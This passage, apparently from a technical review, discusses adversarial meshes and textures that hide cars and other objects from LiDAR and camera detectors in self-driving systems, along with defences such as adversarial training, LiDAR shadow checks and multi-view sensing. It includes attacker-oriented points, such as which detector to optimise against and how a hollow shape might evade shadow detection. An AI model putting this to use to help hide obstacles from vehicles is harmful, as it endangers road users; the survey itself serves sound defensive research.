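The attack transfers much better from PointPillars to PIXOR than the other way round. The PointPillars mesh hides 54.9% of cars from PIXOR, nearly as many as from PointPillars itself, but the PIXOR mesh hides only 8.2% from PointPillars.

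Even this 8.2% may not be due to transfer. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a plain sphere lowered PointPillars' bird's-eye-view mAP by 7.1%. The two figures measure different things on different copies of the detector, but they suggest the PIXOR mesh affects PointPillars little more than any object of its size would.

The mesh optimised against PointRCNN hides about as many cars from PIXOR (33.3%) as from PointRCNN (32.3%), but the same doubt applies, because an unaltered canoe hid 26.9% of cars from PIXOR. The paper does not give transfer rates for an unoptimised sphere, which would show how much of each figure comes from the optimised shape.

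If an attacker doesn't know which detector a car uses, PointPillars is the best of the four to optimise a mesh on. The mesh optimised on PointPillars hides at least 28.4% of cars from every detector, while the two PIXOR meshes barely work against PointPillars.

Knowing the detector's design helps an attacker a great deal. When Tu and colleagues swapped the meshes between their two copies of the ordinary PIXOR, the mesh made for the first copy hid 53.9% of cars from the second, and the mesh made for the second hid 73.5% from the first. An attacker who knows the design could therefore train a private copy and develop a mesh against it. However, Tu and colleagues trained both copies on the same dataset, and a manufacturer's training data would probably differ from the attacker's.

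### Why some detectors resist roof objects better

Tu and colleagues explain the differences by how each detector groups laser points and by how many proposals the attacker has to suppress.

PointPillars and PointRCNN process individual points before they merge information from different heights, whereas PIXOR receives a grid of filled and empty cells. The researchers suggest that the extra processing of individual points makes a detector more robust to objects on a roof. This would also explain why the attacks transfer in only one direction, since a mesh that defeats the more robust design can also defeat the simpler one.

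PointPillars' design suggests one way this could work. A small network calculates a list of features for every point, and the detector keeps only the highest value of each feature in each vertical column. If a point on the car gives a feature the value 0.8, extra points from a roof object can raise that value but cannot directly lower it. The protection is incomplete because the network also uses each point's distance from the average position in its column, and the object's points shift that average.

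To test the effect of grouping, Tu and colleagues built PIXOR*, a version of PIXOR that sorts points into columns as PointPillars does. They kept the backbone (the main part of the network) and the training procedure the same. Under attack, PIXOR* kept a much higher recall than PIXOR. They attribute the whole difference to how the detector receives its input.

This is a good test, because comparing PIXOR directly with PointPillars would have changed the backbone as well. But the column version adds a small trainable network, so the two detectors differ in more than input format. The test also used only one trained copy of each, and copies of the same detector can differ by several percentage points.

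The two original versions of PIXOR allow a second comparison with the same backbone. Replacing filled and empty cells with densities hardly changed the attack's success rate (77.3% and 80.9%), and meshes made for either version also worked well against the other. A more detailed input is therefore not enough to make PIXOR robust. How a detector processes individual points seems to matter more.

The advantage of processing single points may also be limited to added objects. Liu and colleagues found that PointPillars tolerated a small part added behind a car much better than PIXOR did, and they suggest that it can still recognise the largely intact car. But when they reshaped the rear of the car itself, PointPillars missed the car about as often as PIXOR did.

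The second explanation, the number of proposals, applies mainly to PointRCNN. Tu and colleagues support it by noting that their attack on this detector succeeds more often at greater distances, where there are fewer laser points. This is consistent with the explanation, but distance changes many other things that could also affect the success rate. A more direct test would limit the number of proposals in PointRCNN while keeping the rest of the detector and the distance the same.

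### Newer camera detectors and texture attacks

Phute and colleagues attacked some newer camera detectors in *ALLUDE*, but only by changing textures. The attacks succeeded 56% of the time against Faster R-CNN, 48% against DETR and 38% against YOLOv11, which dates from 2024. The rates fall from the oldest detector to the newest, so newer detectors may be more robust.

The data do not show that any of the three detectors is more vulnerable than the others, and the researchers do not claim this. They had only 86 usable cases, about 29 per detector, which gives a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way for each detector. Their statistical test gives p = 0.75, so differences as large as those observed would be common even if all three detectors were equally vulnerable. In their model, the choice of detector explained less than 1% of the variation, compared with 22% for the choice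 of object.

The attacks also used different loss functions for different detectors. For DETR and YOLOv11, the loss favoured any classification error, while for Faster R-CNN it targeted the box that the detector had drawn around the unaltered object. This may explain some of the difference in success.

Even a clear ranking of detectors against texture attacks would not apply to reshaped meshes. The texture attacks could change each colour value by up to 128 on a scale of 255, anywhere on the surface the program was allowed to alter, whereas reshaping an object changes only its shading and outlines. A detector that relies heavily on outlines might resist a new texture but fail when the outline changes.

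Texture attacks succeeded on all 8 traffic lights and 8 of 10 buses, but on only 1 of 10 pedestrians and none of 10 fire hydrants. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians and hydrants largely by their silhouettes, which a texture cannot change. If so, these could be among the easier objects to hide by reshaping. The researchers also suggest that the results may differ because textures wrap around each object differently, so the same permitted change does not have the same visible effect on each.

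### Training with strange loads on the roof

An attacker who knows about a defence can optimise a new mesh against it, so a convincing test has to repeat the attack on the defended detector rather than only reuse old meshes. Tu and colleagues repeated the attack for two ways of retraining PIXOR.

In the first, they put random objects on car roofs in the training scans. The program makes each object as follows:

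1. Choose between 50 and 200 random points around a centre and connect them into a solid built of tetrahedra, which are pyramids with four triangular faces.
2. Remove up to 300 tetrahedra from the outside at random, without splitting the solid into separate pieces.
3. Use the surface of what remains as a closed mesh, and place it on one randomly chosen car in the scene.

This method, a form of *data augmentation*, requires no knowledge of how the attacker will optimise a mesh.

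The second method, *adversarial training*, trains the detector with added meshes that are optimised against it. Running a complete attack after every change to the detector would take too long, so the researchers alternated between one update to the mesh and one to the detector, starting again from a new random mesh every 30 steps.

The table gives the share of cars that each optimised object hid. For the mesh grown from a sphere, the researchers reran the optimisation on the defended detectors.

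| Object on the roof | No defence | Random meshes in training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh grown from a sphere | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Canoe | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Bicycle | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| Couch | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Table | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Cabinet | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Chair | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

Both defences help a lot and barely affect ordinary detection. On the standard validation scans, average precision was 74.37% without a defence, 74.92% with random meshes and 73.97% with adversarial training. Differences this small could easily come from the random starting point of the training.

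The random meshes also made PIXOR better at handling harmless loads. An unaltered couch hid 23.3% of cars without the defence, while an optimised couch hid only 12.4% with it. The same comparison holds for the other five everyday objects, so the method is useful even if nobody attacks a car this way.

Adversarial training did better than training on random meshes for all seven objects, but often by only a few points. Training on random meshes is simpler and gives most of the benefit.

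The canoe remained the most successful object under both defences, possibly because it is 3.51 metres long. The random points have a standard deviation of 0.5, presumably in metres, so most lie within a metre of the centre, whereas the canoe's ends are 1.75 metres from its middle. Few training objects would have been that long. Adding longer random objects would be an easy way to test this.

Tu and colleagues tested both defences only on PIXOR and only with objects on a car's roof, so it is unclear whether the training would also help against a mesh behind or beside the car. The ordinary PIXOR blocks gradients, so the attacker had to use a genetic algorithm, and a stronger search might find meshes that it missed. They acknowledge that the defence is incomplete and suggest that full adversarial training could reduce the attack's remaining success rate.

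Similar methods worked much less well against reshaped cones and other objects in the road. Hau and colleagues report that neither adversarial training nor transforming the input before detection effectively reduced the success rate of the 2021 attack on combined camera and LiDAR detection. That attack may have been harder to train against because the attacker could optimise a new shape for every scene, though the detectors and objects also differed.

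An obvious defence against a mesh near the target is to stop the detector from using the target's surroundings. Saha and colleagues restricted YOLOv2 in this way. Their version resisted patches but was much less accurate on ordinary images, and they did not test it with meshes.

### Looking for the shadow of a hidden object

Another approach leaves the detector as it is and checks its output against the laser scan. Hau and colleagues search for LiDAR shadows, the empty areas that objects leave behind them in the scan, in a region 10 metres wide and 30 metres long in front of the car:

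1. Take a thin layer of the scan near the ground, divide it into cubes 30 cm wide and group neighbouring empty cubes into shadows.
2. Follow the lines from the sensor to each shadow and collect the laser points along the way. These points belong to whatever blocks the beams.
3. Discard the points that lie inside a box from the detector.
4. Group the remaining points and draw a box around each group. Each box marks an obstacle that the detector may have missed.

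The length of a shadow depends on the heights of the object and the sensor. For an object lower than the sensor on a flat road,

shadow length = d × h / (H − h)

where d is the object's distance from the sensor, h its height and H the height of the sensor. With a sensor 1.73 metres above the road, a traffic cone 1 metre high and 7 metres away leaves a shadow about 9.6 metres long. A plank 10 cm high at the same distance leaves one of only 43 cm, little more than a single cube. The method is therefore best at finding tall objects, which are usually also the more dangerous ones to hit.

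In 7,480 scenes from KITTI, the method found 10,259 of the 10,426 labelled objects in the region, or 98.4%. The others were so close to the edge of the region that their shadows fell outside it. The boxes were usually too small, because they enclosed only the points the method had grouped together. The near edge of a box was on average 1.8 metres from the correct position.

In these tests, Hau and colleagues imitated an attack by deleting an object's label, as if a detector had missed it, rather than using adversarial meshes. This matters less for a mesh on a car's roof, because the car still blocks the same beams. But if the target itself is reshaped, the size of its shadow depends on the new shape, so the 98.4% figure may not apply.

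The hollow structure in the attack on shared perception could get around this defence. It lets laser beams from behind through, so it probably leaves very little shadow in that direction. The researchers designed it for a different purpose, and an attacker could build such a shape without knowing about the defence.

An attacker cannot fill a solid object's shadow by reshaping the mesh, because no laser beam reaches the area behind the object. The attacker would need a device that sends false laser returns to the sensor. Hau and colleagues recognise this possibility but leave it to future work.

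False alarms and speed are more immediate problems. The researchers report a false positive rate of 11.9%, which they attribute to real objects that are not labelled in the dataset, such as road dividers and traffic lights. The method cannot tell a road divider from a hidden car. It also takes 36.5 seconds per scene, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 500 metres in that time. The method can currently help to analyse recorded drives, but it is far too slow to prevent a collision.

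A simpler check may provide much of the same benefit. Autoware can group nearby laser points into obstacles without a neural network, and software can compare these groups with the detector's output. Hau and colleagues mention this alternative but do not measure how the two methods compare.

### Looking from more than one position

A mesh that hides an object from one position may fail from another, so moving the camera could help a detector find the object. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents REIN-EAD, a system that does this with two networks. The first combines the current image with information stored from earlier ones. The second chooses the next camera movement, and during training it is rewarded for movements that make the prediction more accurate and less uncertain.

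The researchers tested the REIN-EAD defence with YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLO, on 41 vehicles in CARLA. They put an optimised patch on the side of each vehicle, covering a quarter of its bounding box in the first view. Without a defence, average precision fell from 81.0% to between 28.5% and 38.9%, depending on the attack. With REIN-EAD, it was 83.2% without a patch and between 82.0% and 82.9% with one.

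These results are for coloured patches, not reshaped meshes. A patch on one side is also easier to defend against, because the camera can move until it sees a part of the vehicle that the attacker has not changed. A reshaped object may have no unchanged side. Apollo's LiDAR detector missed the printed cube in almost every frame of a drive around it, so changing position is not always enough to detect a reshaped object.

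In a face recognition test, moving the camera at random was enough to reduce the success rate of three ordinary patch attacks from almost 100% to less than 10%. But an attack designed to work from many angles still succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 98.0% without movement. The complete REIN-EAD system reduced that attack's success rate to 7.4%, so here too the defence depends on how the system chooses and combines views.

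REIN-EAD is less effective against attacks adapted to it. In tests on classifying 3D objects, ordinary white-box attacks succeeded in 3% to 4% of cases, while an adapted attack succeeded in 29.0%. That was still the lowest rate among the defences Yang and colleagues compared. One of the ordinary attacks is called MeshAdv, but in these tests it changed only the objects' texture, not their shape.

A camera that can move freely around an object also has an advantage over a car on a road, which mostly sees an obstacle from a narrow range of angles as it approaches. The car has to decide in time to brake and can rarely drive around the obstacle to see it from the side.

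Sharing detections between vehicles can help, because other vehicles see the object from different angles. In the attack on shared perception, PointPillars missed a car with a reshaped rear in 90.8% of the frames from the vehicle behind it. When that vehicle merged its detections with those of the other vehicles, the miss rate fell to 24.4%. On real scans with simulated points added, it fell from 78.0% to 25.8%. However, the altered car was meant to stay recognisable from the side, and sharing would help less against an object that is hard to detect from every direction.

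Sharing data between vehicles also lets this attack damage a vehicle's reputation, because the network can come to distrust a vehicle that misses the hidden object. Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called TrustReflect, in which each vehicle checks its own data for inconsistencies and marks doubtful regions. The other vehicles then ignore those regions when assessing its reliability. With PointPillars and the trust system MATE, TrustReflect reduced the share of scenes in which the network wrongly distrusted the attacked vehicle from 87.8% to 28.6%. It does not help that vehicle detect the hidden object.
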